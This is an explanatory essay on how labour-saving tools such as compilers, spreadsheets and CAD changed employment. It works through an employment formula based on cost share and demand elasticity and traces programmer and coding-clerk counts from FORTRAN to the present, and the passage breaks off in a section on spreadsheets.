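# How compilers, spreadsheets and computer-aided design changed employment, and what that suggests for AI researchers

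## What decides whether automating part of a job shrinks or expands it?

Automation usually takes over some of the tasks in an occupation and leaves the rest. In the second half of the twentieth century, three tools automated tasks that trained people had done by hand. Compilers translate programs from high-level languages, which resemble mathematics or English, into machine instructions, a translation programmers used to do themselves. Spreadsheets recalculate a whole table when one figure changes, which used to take bookkeeping clerks and accountants hours. Computer-aided design (CAD) took over much of the drawing and redrawing done by drafters, who turn engineers' and architects' designs into technical drawings.

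AI systems now write and run the code for many AI experiments, so AI researchers face a question that programmers, clerks and drafters faced earlier, which is whether automating part of a job shrinks or expands it. The same kind of tool can leave one occupation larger and another smaller. James Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) gives the example of desktop publishing software, which arrived in the 1980s and left the United States with fewer typesetters and more graphic designers. Much of the explanation is how buyers respond when work becomes cheaper, which a short formula can express once we define "larger".

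### Four measures that can disagree

Head count is the number of people who hold a job, and share is that number as a proportion of total employment. Pay is what those people earn. Quantity of work is how much of the product people and machines make.

An occupation can add workers while its share of a larger group falls, as happened with radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. According to American Medical Association counts cited in a 2022 article by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of radiologists working mainly in patient care rose 30 percent, from 28,444 in 2000 to 37,068 in 2019. Over the same years their share of all physicians slipped from 4.39 to 4.26 percent, so whether they gained or lost ground depends on the measure. Such differences are common because total employment keeps growing. In the occupations that the Bureau could follow from 1999 to 2018,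 jobs grew by 17 percent, so an occupation that added 10 percent lost share.

Pay can move differently from both employment and the quantity of work. American computer programmers earned a median of $98,670 in 2024, about twice the median for all workers, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the occupation to shrink by 6 percent by 2034. An employer that stops hiring beginners raises the average pay of its staff without giving anyone a rise. Pay also depends on whether a tool takes over the easy or the hard tasks in a job. Of the three measures, the quantity of work is the most likely to rise, because people rarely buy less of a service when it gets cheaper, but it is the least useful for judging how workers fare.

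Head count, share and pay all depend on who is counted under a job title, and that changes over time. The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?*, a post on a computing historian's blog, notes that the Bureau began to track programmers only in 1972 and changed its categories in 1983 and again in 2000. For the first ten years, three categories covered everybody in computing. The later list has about a dozen, and some of the programmers who vanished from the statistics after 2000 had only been reclassified. Even current counts differ by a factor of almost three. Fortune (2025) reported that programming jobs had fallen to about half of a peak above 700,000, or some 350,000, while the Bureau's handbook of occupations gives 121,200 for 2024. Hiring and firing could not produce that gap between counts a few months apart, so the two must define the occupation differently.

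The boundary between occupations also moves for good reasons. According to the handbook, employers ask some programmers to design programs, which is normally software developers' work, and the harder programming tasks are likely to shift to developers. A worker can therefore move from a shrinking occupation to a growing one just by changing title. According to the Bureau's 2022 article, firms often respond to labour-saving tools by redefining the job, so that the same people spend longer on other tasks. One title may also cover very different jobs. Tax software threatens accountants who mostly prepare returns but may not affect other accountants.

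### The employment formula

For an occupation that makes some product, such as drawings, sets of accounts or yards of cloth, we can set employment, the product's price and the quantity sold all equal to 1 before a new tool arrives. Three numbers then determine what happens.

The number *k* is the fraction of human hours still needed per unit of the product. It is often much closer to 1 than you would guess from a demonstration of the tool. The Bureau's article cites Dana Remus and Frank Levy, who found that lawyers spent only about 4 percent of their billed hours reviewing documents, so software that did all of that review would still leave *k* at about 0.96.

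The number *s* is the cost share of labour, the fraction of the product's total cost that pays for this human work. The rest pays for materials, machines, rent and other people's wages.

The number *e* is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

The tool removes a fraction 1 − *k* of the hours, and those hours made up *s* of the cost, so the cost of a unit falls by *s*(1 − *k*). If competition forces sellers to hand the whole saving to buyers, the new price is

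price = 1 − *s*(1 − *k*).

With constant elasticity, buyers now take a quantity equal to that price raised to the power −*e*. Each unit needs only *k* of the old hours. Multiplying the two gives

employment = *k* × [1 − *s*(1 − *k*)]^(−*e*).

The *k* in front is the labour the tool saves. The bracket is the scale effect, the extra employment created because a cheaper product sells more.

If labour is the only cost (*s* = 1) and the tool halves the hours needed per unit (*k* = 0.5), the price also halves. The effect on employment then depends on how much more buyers purchase at the lower price. If *e* = 0.5, employment falls by 29 percent. If *e* = 1, buyers purchase twice as much and employment stays the same. If *e* = 1.5, employment rises by 41 percent. Bessen derives the same threshold of 1 in a later paper, writing employment as demand divided by output per hour.

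Labour is almost never the only cost, and this changes the picture more than one might expect. Let labour make up 70 percent of the cost and let demand be very responsive, with *e* = 3:

| Hours still needed per unit (*k*) | Price | Quantity bought | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 3.6 | 1.82 |
| 0.21 | 0.45 | 11.2 | 2.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 19.7 | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 34.6 | 0.35 |

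Employment more than doubles and then collapses, although buyers' responsiveness to price never changes. The other 30 percent of the cost limits how far the price can fall, so the quantity sold can never exceed about 37 times its original level, while the hours per unit can keep falling towards zero. Employment peaks when about a fifth of those hours remain and returns to its starting level when a little over 3 percent remain. Partial automation can therefore add jobs that near-complete automation removes, and the fall can't be predicted from head count during the rise.

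The pattern in the table arises because a further small saving of labour raises employment only while *e* times labour's current share of the cost is greater than 1. That share falls from 70 percent at the start to 54 percent when the tool has removed half the hours and 19 percent when it has removed nine-tenths, so the elasticity needed to keep jobs growing rises from 1.4 to 1.9 to 5.3.

By the same rule, automation is more likely to cut jobs when workers' pay is a small part of a product's cost. If a tool halves the hours they spend on each unit, keeping the same number of workers requires a price elasticity of demand of 1.6 when their pay is 70 percent of the cost, 4.3 when it is 30 percent, and about 27 when it is 5 percent. Hardly any market responds that strongly to price. Cheaper drawings, for example, do little to increase orders for buildings.

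*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) makes a similar point using a simulation that includes hiring and firing, in which firms can fill posts with people or AI workers. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, the arrival of AI workers raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points. The rise was 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8. In every case, AI ended up doing about a third of the work. The simulation is not evidence about any real labour market, but it does show that an elasticity somewhat above 1 does not necessarily protect workers.

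The formula assumes the tool is free, but a costly tool cuts the price by less. It also assumes sellers pass the whole saving on to buyers. A firm with few competitors can instead keep the saving as profit, in which case the price doesn't change and employment falls to *k*. Wages are assumed to be fixed too, but if few people can do the job, a surge in demand will partly raise pay, and employment will grow less. The least realistic assumption is probably that *e* stays the same however cheap the product becomes.

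### Rise and fall in cloth, steel and cars

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, follows the American cloth, steel and car industries over a century or more and finds that employment in each rose and then fell. All three spent more decades gaining jobs than losing them, though productivity rose fast throughout. Recent decades alone would suggest that automation destroys jobs. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in broadwoven cloth and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in primary steel. But during the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the hours of work needed more than tripled, before any allowance for imports.

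Bessen argues that *e* falls as a product gets cheaper. He notes in a shorter article that the average adult in the early nineteenth century owned one set of clothes, so people bought much more cloth as it got cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century closets were full, and further price drops increased sales only slightly.

A buyer purchases cloth for every use worth more than the price *p*, so demand is 1 − *F*(*p*), where *F*(*p*) is the proportion of possible uses worth less than *p*. The elasticity of demand is *p* times the density of uses worth exactly *p*, divided by 1 − *F*(*p*). For several common distributions, including the normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform, the elasticity is above 1 when the price is high and below 1 when it is low.

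An exponential demand curve is the easiest case to follow, because its elasticity is proportional to the price. If labour is the only cost and units are chosen so that the elasticity equals the price, employment rises to five times its starting level as the price of cloth falls from 4 to 1. Employment peaks there and then declines, and at a price of 0.05 it is about 65 percent of its starting level. Faster technical progress makes employment rise faster before the peak and fall faster after it.

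Bessen fitted a lognormal version of the model to consumption per person. He estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He rightly calls these estimates very rough. The close fit between his curves and the data is weaker evidence than it looks, because two series that both climb smoothly for a century will usually fit each other closely.

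The timing is more persuasive. Cotton consumption took off after the power loom reached the United States in 1814, steel after American mills adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and cars after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913. Rising income, the main rival explanation, does not easily explain why these take-offs began with an invention, although richer people do want more cloth, up to a point. Incomes also changed less than prices did. Between 1810 and 2011, real income per person in the United States rose about thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton rose more than eight hundredfold.

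Income still affects which products people stop buying more of. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that as households get richer, they keep buying more health care but not more cars and fridges. The review also criticizes much of the economic literature on automation for focusing on how easily machines replace workers and ignoring what customers then buy.

Three manufacturing industries are a small sample, and Bessen cautions that demand in the markets AI affects may not follow the same pattern as demand for cloth. His model also leaves out imports, which pushed employment below its predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995. It is unclear what saturated demand would look like for software, financial analysis or scientific experiments.

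His distinction between partial and complete automation is better supported. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, he finds only one, the elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a different technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. During the nineteenth century, machines removed 98 percent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose. With the illustrative numbers in the table, a 98 percent saving would have cut employment by about a third. The number of weavers rose partly because population and income grew, and the formula holds both fixed. Once machines do the last 2 percent as well, *k* is zero and so is employment, however much demand grows.

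### What the formula leaves out

Sometimes a new tool shifts work to users instead of automating it, and the people who used to order the work do it themselves. Airline passengers who check in at a kiosk do what a ticket agent used to do, and Bessen points out that self-service can even raise the total labour involved. The agents still lose their jobs, and the Bureau counted 222,300 reservation and ticket agents in 1999 and 142,500 in 2009. Official statistics record the agents' hours as saved but omit the passengers' hours, so a formula based on recorded hours will count the transfer of work as a saving.

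A neighbouring occupation may also pick up the work. Before desktop publishing, a designer drew a page, sent it to a typesetter, marked corrections on the proof and sent it back. With the software, the designer could change the page on the screen, so it made sense for the designer to finish the job. Cheaper pages may well have brought in more customers, but the typesetters did not benefit. Because designers had been the typesetters' customers, this was also a shift of work to users, though these users were paid professionals. Bessen describes the pattern as "humans using machines to replace other humans", and his regressions on computer use suggest that it is common across American occupations.

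New tasks work in the opposite direction. The formula compares the hours needed for the same product before and after, but a cheaper tool often changes what people ask for. In the Bureau's example of legal work, automatic document review may give lawyers and paralegals more time for other, perhaps new, tasks without reducing the number of jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports evidence from census records that most Americans now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. That is reassuring about total employment, but the people in the old occupations may not be the ones who get the new jobs.

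The formula compares the starting point with the eventual equilibrium and leaves out the path between them. Demand can take decades to respond, as buyers discover uses for something that used to be too expensive to consider, while an employer can stop hiring next month. Even in the case with the worst losses in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, more jobs were lost in an average run through posts that firms never filled (13.0) than through layoffs (8.6). Ordinary turnover can also hide a decline. The Bureau's handbook projects that American programming jobs will fall by about 720 a year until 2034, yet it still projects about 5,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. An occupation can therefore shrink for a long time without anyone being dismissed, and the people who lose out are those who would have entered it.

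### The Jevons paradox

Arguments that AI will increase the demand for human work often appeal to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better engines would exhaust Britain's coal sooner, because cheaper power would make new uses worthwhile and coal saved in one place would be used in another. Many of his contemporaries hoped that better engines and furnaces would make the coal last longer. His best example is Scottish iron, where the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount while total coal consumption rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. The fuel savings cannot have caused all of that growth, since railways and shipbuilding were also driving up demand for iron.

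The arithmetic is the employment formula with coal in place of labour. Here *k* is the coal still needed per ton, *s* is coal's share of the cost of iron, and the paradox occurs whenever the result is greater than 1. The paradox therefore concerns whichever resource is being used more efficiently, which may be human labour when a tool makes people's hours go further, but may well be the tool itself when the tool gets better and cheaper.

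*The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence* (2026), an essay in the newsletter arachnemag, applies the idea to office work and argues that fears of job losses are misplaced, because firms will use cheap machine intelligence to launch products they could not have offered before. The essay quotes a critic, Clay Wren, who replies that some markets are bounded and asks whether anyone believes in endless demand for tax preparation. Wren is probably right about some services and wrong about others, and only data on each can settle which. One of the essay's readers raised a deeper difficulty, that uses for intelligence may multiply but AI may do the new work. In the last row of the table above, where *k* = 0.01, customers buy nearly 35 times as much as before. The tool does about 34 times the old total amount of work and people do about a third of the old total, so two-thirds of the jobs are gone even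 though consumption has soared, as Jevons would expect.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) draws this distinction in a case close to research. The paper proposes that as AI models become cheaper at judging the quality of work, organisations will commission far more judging, and the increase will be in the use of machine evaluation. It also warns against treating the analogy as a law. Use may hardly grow if price was holding back few evaluations, or if checking and integrating the results costs more than producing them, since the AI's price is then a small part of the total cost.

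According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox extends to human labour only if demand responds strongly to price and human skill is a necessary complement to the tasks that the machine takes over. The paper expresses the second condition through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily technology and labour replace each other. It illustrates this with values of 0.5 and 5, weighting technology and labour equally. At 0.5, output drops to zero if nobody works, however good the technology becomes. At 5, technology alone produces 42 percent of the original output, rising to 84 percent when its efficiency doubles and 168 percent when it doubles again.

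## Did compilers reduce the number of programmers?

Between 1958 and 1980 the number of programmers in the United States grew from several thousand to about 300,000, even as compilers came into general use and took over much of their old work. The scale effect probably explains much of the growth, since firms ordered many more programs once programs became cheaper, although computers were getting cheaper too. But the clerks who only translated programs into machine code disappeared as a separate occupation, and much later the number of people with the title "programmer" fell while the number of "software developers" grew rapidly.

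### One formula, before and after

In the early 1950s a programmer had to spell out every elementary step that the computer would take. Take the formula *y* = *ax* + *b*. On the IBM 704, a machine for scientific work that IBM announced in 1954, it takes four instructions:

| Instruction | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| LDQ A | copies *a* from memory into the processor |
| FMP X | multiplies it by *x* |
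| FAD B | adds *b* |
| STO Y | stores the result in memory as *y* |

FORTRAN, the high-level language that IBM released for its 704 computer in April 1957, lets a programmer multiply two numbers and add a third in one line, `Y = A*X + B`. The compiler translates that line into machine instructions.

Even the four-instruction version spares the programmer some work, because each letter stands for a place in memory and a simple program called an assembler replaces the letters with numerical addresses. But assembly language still needs one line for every machine instruction, so the programmer has to choose each instruction and keep track of what the processor is holding.

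Tables of numbers were harder. The obvious way to find an entry is to multiply its column number by the length of a column, then add its row number and a starting address. Good programmers noticed when a program was moving steadily through a table, and added a constant to the previous address instead of multiplying. The 704 had only three registers for keeping these running positions, so programmers had to decide which ones to keep there. John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, thought programmers were right to regard this as creative work, and recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1978) that much of their effort went into getting round the shortcomings of the machines.

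### Why IBM built FORTRAN

Backus's main argument to his managers was about money. In 1954 the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and the computer spent between a quarter and a half of its time on debugging (finding and correcting mistakes in programs). If people and machine each made up half of the cost, debugging added an eighth to a quarter of the total to the programmers' half, bringing programming and debugging together to between five-eighths and three-quarters of the cost of running the centre. Backus expected this share to rise as computers got cheaper.

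In the employment formula, labour had a high cost share, so a labour-saving tool could cut the price substantially. Cheaper machines helped keep that share high. In the earlier worked example, employment eventually fell because non-labour costs stayed constant. In computing, the largest non-labour cost was the machine, and its price kept falling.

Other people had already promised "automatic programming". Most of their systems gave programmers more convenient instructions but made the computer five or ten times slower. Backus recalled enthusiasts who credited their systems with "almost human abilities" to understand what the user wanted, when in practice the systems were clumsy and full of exceptions. Programmers reasonably concluded from this experience that nobody could automate the writing of efficient programs.

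Backus's own group also promised too much. In its preliminary report of November 1954, it wrote that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". The group told customers the compiler would be ready in about six months, but it took more than two years. Backus admits the group was hopelessly optimistic about debugging, and the first version gave users little help in finding their mistakes.

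The group did keep its promise about speed. Its members believed that customers would reject FORTRAN if compiled programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so they treated the language design as a simple preliminary and put most of their effort into the compiler. The compiler moved calculations out of loops and rearranged expressions, sometimes in ways its builders would not have thought of when programming by hand. This removed the sceptics' main objection, because a firm no longer had to choose between cheap programming and fast programs.

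### What General Motors saved

George Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at the General Motors Research Laboratories when FORTRAN arrived, gives the fullest account of the savings. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, he explains that the laboratories' 15 to 20 full-time programmers were a bottleneck. FORTRAN promised to make them faster, but it was more important to Ryckman that the language was close enough to algebra for engineers and scientists to take a class and then write programs themselves.

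Studies at the laboratories found that FORTRAN reduced the effort of programming and coding by a factor of 5 to 10 compared with assembly language. That figure excludes the time spent formulating and analysing the problem, which the compiler did not shorten. The total cost of a typical program, including computer time for compiling and debugging, fell by a factor of 2.5.

These figures fit Backus's. If programming and debugging made up three-quarters of the cost and FORTRAN removed four-fifths of that, the cost would fall to 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4 of its old level, a reduction by Ryckman's factor of two and a half. The match is exact partly by luck, because three-quarters is the top of Backus's range.

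If each program takes a fifth of the hours, the laboratories would have to use five times as many programs to keep the same number of people coding. With the price down by a factor of 2.5, that implies a price elasticity of demand of about 1.8. If each program takes a tenth of the hours, the elasticity has to be about 2.5. Bessen's rough estimate for cotton cloth in 1810 lies between the two, so the requirement is high but not absurd for a product that few people yet have.

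The laboratories' demand for computing rose quickly. By the end of 1957, eight months after FORTRAN arrived, FORTRAN programs accounted for 40 percent of the load on their 704. A large part of this was old work that programmers had converted from assembly language, but Ryckman says that groups outside the programming staff contributed more. He estimates that the workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if the staff had continued alone in assembly language. Programs also became larger and more complex, so comparing their costs with those of the old programs soon made little sense.

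Ryckman's account is good evidence that people wrote more programs, but it is weak evidence about programmers' jobs because he does not say how many programmers the laboratories employed afterwards. Much of the growth came from engineers writing their own programs, much as airport kiosks replaced ticket agents by having passengers check themselves in. But since the programmers had been a bottleneck, many of the engineers' programs were probably ones that nobody would otherwise have written. That kind of shift threatens programmers' jobs much less than kiosks threatened ticket agents' jobs, because passengers who used a kiosk would otherwise have checked in with an agent.

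Other owners of the 704 took to FORTRAN quickly. Backus cites a survey of 26 sites in April 1958, a year after the release. More than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems, and almost all used it for some. By that autumn there were about 66 of these computers at some 60 sites, and FORTRAN was producing more than half of their machine instructions.

In 1959 a committee of computer makers, users and government agencies designed COBOL, a high-level language for business work such as payrolls and billing. Its statements resemble English more than algebra, so a line of a payroll program might read `MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY`. COBOL probably mattered more for employment than FORTRAN did, because more of the jobs were in offices than in laboratories. How much labour it saved is less certain, because Ryckman's figures come from scientific and engineering programs, and business programs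 contain little algebra and much sorting and copying of records.

### What became of the coders

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958) as a guide to computer jobs for young people choosing a career. It describes programming as four steps: analysing the problem, drawing a diagram of the order of operations, writing detailed instructions and testing them on the computer. Some large offices also employed a coding clerk, who converted the programmer's instructions into machine code.

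The Labor Department was drafting official codes for these occupations at the time. It put coding clerks in the same broad group as keypunch operators and typists, and programmers with systems analysts, who planned in outline how a computer would handle an operation. Programming thus included both clerical and professional work, and the compiler automated the clerical work.

Few coding clerks are likely to have lost their jobs, because there were probably never many of them. Paschell and Willis note that in many companies the programmers did their own coding. But the occupation did not last. A 1974 study by the same Bureau divided computer workers into five occupations, none of which was coding clerk, and described coding as something programmers might do. Programmers took over the coding that remained, as designers took over typesetting.

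Coding clerks could not necessarily become programmers. Paschell and Willis report that most employers preferred men as trainee programmers and were reluctant to pay for training women, whom they expected to leave when they married or had children. Most clerical computer workers were women. A typist could easily become a keypunch operator, but a woman who might have become a coding clerk would have found it harder to become a programmer.

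Paschell and Willis foresaw some of this. They wrote that automatic programming had already removed some routine work, and that its wider use might reduce the need for some types of programmer and raise the qualifications others needed. They still expected employment to keep growing, because more firms would install computers and firms that already had computers would find more uses for them.

### From several thousand to 176,500

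Paschell and Willis put the number of programmers in 1958 at "several thousand", and their other figures imply roughly 3,600 to 8,400. A company with one large computer might employ 10 to 30 programmers, and one with a medium-sized computer 2 or 3. By early 1958 firms and government agencies had installed about 200 large and 800 medium-sized systems.

*Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), which left out coding clerks, used census and employer data to count 176,500 programmers in 1970. That is between 20 and 50 times the number in 1958, and compilers were in use throughout that period. Employment in all computer occupations, which also included operators, repairers, systems analysts and keypunch operators, more than quadrupled during the 1960s to 765,000.

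Employers had trouble filling the posts. Critchlow and colleagues report that the gap between demand for computer staff and supply was widening because few colleges taught the subject and people who could teach it earned more in business. Private computer schools opened to fill the gap, but some had poor teachers and obsolete machines.

The number of programmers per computer probably fell during this growth. A 1971 commercial directory listed about 35,000 computer systems, which its publisher believed to be roughly 65 percent of the American total. That suggests about 54,000 systems with a little over three programmers each, compared with four to eight in 1958. The comparison is crude because the earlier count omits small machines and the later computers were far more powerful. But it is the pattern one would expect if tools reduced the labour needed for each computer while the number of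 computers grew much faster.

The 1970 count by Critchlow and colleagues included people only if their jobs existed because of the computer, and left out engineers and others who used it as a tool. An engineer at General Motors who wrote FORTRAN every day would not have been counted as a programmer. At small sites the manager of the computer department often did the programming, and the statistics missed that work too. So the count understates how many people wrote programs, and the understatement must have grown as high-level languages spread.

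Another estimate, based on the 1970 census and the Labor Department's surveys of local wages, put the number of full-time programmers in 1973 at only 180,000, considerably fewer than earlier reports had given. If both this figure and the 1970 one are right, the occupation barely grew in three years. The economic slowdown of the early 1970s and the restriction to full-time programmers may each be part of the reason. At the time, it would have been reasonable to think that the boom had ended and that high-level languages were catching up with demand.

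### The forecast for 1980

Critchlow and colleagues expected growth to slow. They forecast 250,000 programmers in 1980, an increase of 42 percent over the decade. They had interviewed officials at seven computer manufacturers and collected usable information from 132 sites that used computers, and both groups said programming was getting easier.

The manufacturers argued that simple languages would let managers and other non-specialists use the computer directly, that firms would buy standard programs instead of commissioning their own, and that hardware would take over some common programming functions. One official expected software that could write simpler software to hold the number of programmers steady and lower the skill the job required. Another disagreed because programmers would still have to design the overall system. The manufacturers also had a commercial reason to want fewer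 programmers. Staff were a major part of their customers' costs, and those costs were rising while hardware prices fell.

The 1980 census recorded a third more programmers than forecast. IPUMS's *Codes and Frequencies*, a guide to census samples, lists 3,336 programmers in a 1 percent sample of the population, or about 334,000 people in total. That implies growth of 89 percent since 1970, compared with the forecast of 42 percent.

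The comparison is inexact because the census sample can include people who named programming as their occupation but were not working at the time, and because the Census Bureau had to recast its 1970 and 1980 occupations into common categories. But the forecast would have been right only if a quarter of the 334,000 had been out of work, which is hard to believe when employers could not find enough programmers. Curtis reports in *Computer Manpower*, written at the National Science Foundation in the early 1980s, that unemployment among computer professionals was exceptionally low and that employment in computer science had grown faster than in any other field.

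The forecasters were right that languages would get easier and that packaged programs would spread. They reasoned that better software meant fewer hours of programming per application, which is the *k* in the employment formula. Their mistake was probably to underestimate how many applications people would want. They allowed for new uses, but believed that computers had already reached most potential customers. Their survey could not easily have corrected this belief, because every site in it already had a computer. When asked about new applications, the users mentioned business forecasting most often, and only 12 of the 132 did so.

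The Bureau made this kind of mistake often. *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment* (Carey and Kasunic, 1982) compared an earlier set of its forecasts for 1980 with the outcome in 64 occupations, which did not include programmers. The Bureau had underestimated growth in all 15 of the fastest-growing occupations and did not foresee the decline in 12 of the 18 that shrank. For instance, it expected 480,000 telephone operators, but there were 299,000. Extending a straight line through the previous years' data would have given a closer forecast for 46 of the 64 occupations, though the average error would have been about the same.

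### Keypunch operators

In 1970 the largest computer occupation was keypunch operator, with 300,000 workers. They typed data from paper forms on a machine that punched holes in cards for a computer to read. Critchlow and colleagues forecast that their number would fall to 235,000 by 1980, even though they expected the volume of data to increase greatly.

One threat to keypunch operators' jobs was equipment that could read printed characters. An official at one manufacturer thought a sophisticated unit could replace about ten operators, but only five of the survey sites used such machines, and one that had moved 90 percent of its data entry to them had cut its keypunch staff by just 20 percent.

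The larger threat was the terminal, a keyboard connected directly to the computer. With terminals, airline ticket agents, hospital clerks and bank tellers could enter information as they worked, so nobody had to punch it onto cards later. Like FORTRAN at General Motors, terminals shifted work to users. But the General Motors engineers had used FORTRAN to write programs that would otherwise have waited, while the ticket agents typed in bookings that keypunch operators would have typed, which left less work for the operators.

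Even so, the forecast did not imply mass dismissals, because Critchlow and colleagues expected about 175,000 keypunch operators to leave the labour force during the decade, most of them women with family responsibilities. So the occupation could lose 65,000 jobs and still need about 110,000 new people.

Punched cards disappeared, but people still typed data into computers, and the job became data entry keyer. A Bureau table that Gary Sieling reproduces on a blog shows 234,700 data entry keyers in 2010, with a median wage of $27,450, compared with $33,840 for all occupations. The two counts are forty years apart, so they do not show what happened in between, and their definitions differ. Over that time, total American employment grew from 79 million to 143 million, so the job's share of employment fell by more than half.

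### Programmers and software developers

The number of programmers is harder to track after 1980 because the statistics changed more than once. The Bureau's tables of occupations by industry had relied on the ten-yearly census, but Silvestri (1981) announced in *The National Industry-Occupation Employment Matrix, 1970, 1978, and Projected 1990* that the Bureau planned to switch to its own survey of employers in the early 1980s. Unionstats' *1980 Census/CPS Detailed Occupation Codes*, which lists the categories that the government's household survey used from 1983, classifies programmers as technicians, in the same group as drafters, dental hygienists and airline pilots.

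The more important change came in 2000, when the categories began to separate programmers from several kinds of software specialist. *Computer Programmers*, a copy of the Bureau's handbook page from the 2010s, explains that programmers turn designs by software developers and engineers into instructions that a computer can follow. Paschell and Willis described the coding clerk in similar terms in 1958. In 1970, by contrast, programmers did most of the work, including working out the detailed logic of a program, which is now part of a developer's job.

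The narrower occupation has shrunk quickly. *Computer Programmers* reports 294,900 jobs in 2016 and forecasts a fall of 7 percent, or 21,300 jobs, by 2026. The Bureau's later handbooks report about 147,000 jobs in 2022 and 121,200 in 2024. The occupation halved in six years, before AI coding tools came into wide use, and then kept shrinking. The Bureau again predicted the direction correctly but badly underestimated the size of the change.

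Counts for the same period also depend on who is surveyed. Data USA's *Computer programmers (Legacy)* gives 429,000 programmers in 2017, almost 50% more than the Bureau's figure for the year before. Data USA uses a household survey, in which people describe their own jobs, while the Bureau mainly surveys employers. Many people who call themselves programmers probably have a different job title in their employer's records.

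The Bureau counted about 1.8 million software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers in 2022. The next table compares the main counts with total employment in the same year.

| Year | Occupation | Number | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Programmers | 176,500 | 0.22% |
| 1980 | Programmers | about 334,000 | 0.34% |
| 2016 | Programmers (narrow title) | 294,900 | 0.19% |
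| 2022 | Programmers (narrow title) | about 147,000 | 0.09% |
| 2022 | Developers, quality analysts and testers | about 1.8 million | 1.1% |

The United States had far more people doing programming work in 2022 than in 1970, although fewer had the title "programmer". A fair comparison with 1970 also counts developers, which brings the 2022 total to roughly 1.9 million people, about eleven times the 1970 number and five times the 1970 share of employment. The total includes about 200,000 testers and quality analysts, some of whom do little programming, but leaving them out hardly changes the comparison.

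Compilers probably did not cause the decline of the narrow programmer title, which came about forty years after they were in general use by the 1960s. Offshoring, changes in job titles and better developer tools all fit the timing better. Compilers may have made the decline possible indirectly. When a language handles most of the translation, the person who designs a program can easily write it too, so a firm has less reason to employ someone else to write it.

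### What happened to pay

Pay for programmers varied widely in the 1950s, partly because the job was too new to have a going rate. Paschell and Willis found that in 1957 beginners at companies with large computers started at $3,600 to $5,400 a year. The top salary for a senior programmer ranged from about $7,000 to $12,000, depending on the employer.

The national median pay for programmers was $84,280 in 2018, according to *Computer Programmers*. Consumer prices rose about ninefold between 1957 and 2018, so this is about $9,400 in 1957 dollars. After inflation, a typical programmer in 2018 earned about as much as the best-paid senior programmers at an average company in 1957. Pay rose even in the narrower and supposedly more routine occupation.

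Some of the increase in pay reflects more education. In the survey by Critchlow and colleagues, slightly more than a third of programmers had a bachelor's degree, whereas by 2018 a degree was the usual requirement for a first job. Shortages also pushed pay up. Curtis describes graduates receiving remarkable offers around 1980 and some people doubling their salaries by changing jobs. He thought the shortage's only real effect outside the universities was "a somewhat inflated price for labor", which was drawing people in from other fields.

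The gains have since gone mainly to the developers. CodeGuru's *Occupational Outlook for Programmers and Developers*, a trade site's summary of the Bureau's figures from about 2020, gives median pay of $110,140 for software developers and $89,190 for programmers. Programmers' median pay rose 17 percent between 2018 and 2024 while consumer prices rose about 25 percent, so their pay fell roughly 6 percent after inflation. Their numbers have been falling too, which suggests that employers want less of this work, not that fewer people want to do it.

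## Did spreadsheets reduce the number of accountants?

Accounting had divided its work between two occupations, whereas most programmers did their own coding. Bookkeeping clerks recorded and totalled transactions, while accountants designed, interpreted and vouched for the accounts. After the electronic spreadsheet went on sale in 1979, the number of clerks in the United States fell and the number of accountants rose. Journalists have often cited the rise in accountants as a reassuring example of automation, but the number of accountants fell by almost a fifth in the five years to about 2024.

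### Changing one figure on paper

A spreadsheet was originally a double page of a ledger, ruled into rows and columns. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* explains that the totals from several sheets fed into a larger one, so changing one figure could mean correcting a whole chain of pages. Someone had to erase every total that depended on the figure, add the columns again, add across the rows as a check and copy the results onto the next sheet. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s, said in the 2015 radio report *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* that one small change could take a day.

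Suppose a shop sells 1,000 units a month at $10 each, pays $6 for each unit and spends $3,000 a month on rent and wages, leaving a profit of $1,000 a month. The owner wants to know what would happen if the price fell to $9.50 and sales rose by 10 percent. To update a one-year plan on paper, a clerk must replace the price, units sold, revenue, cost of goods, profit and running total of profit for each month, then correct four annual totals. That makes 76 new figures, which show profit falling to $850 a month. If the owner then asks how far sales would have to rise at the lower price to keep profit at $1,000 a month, the clerk has to start again.

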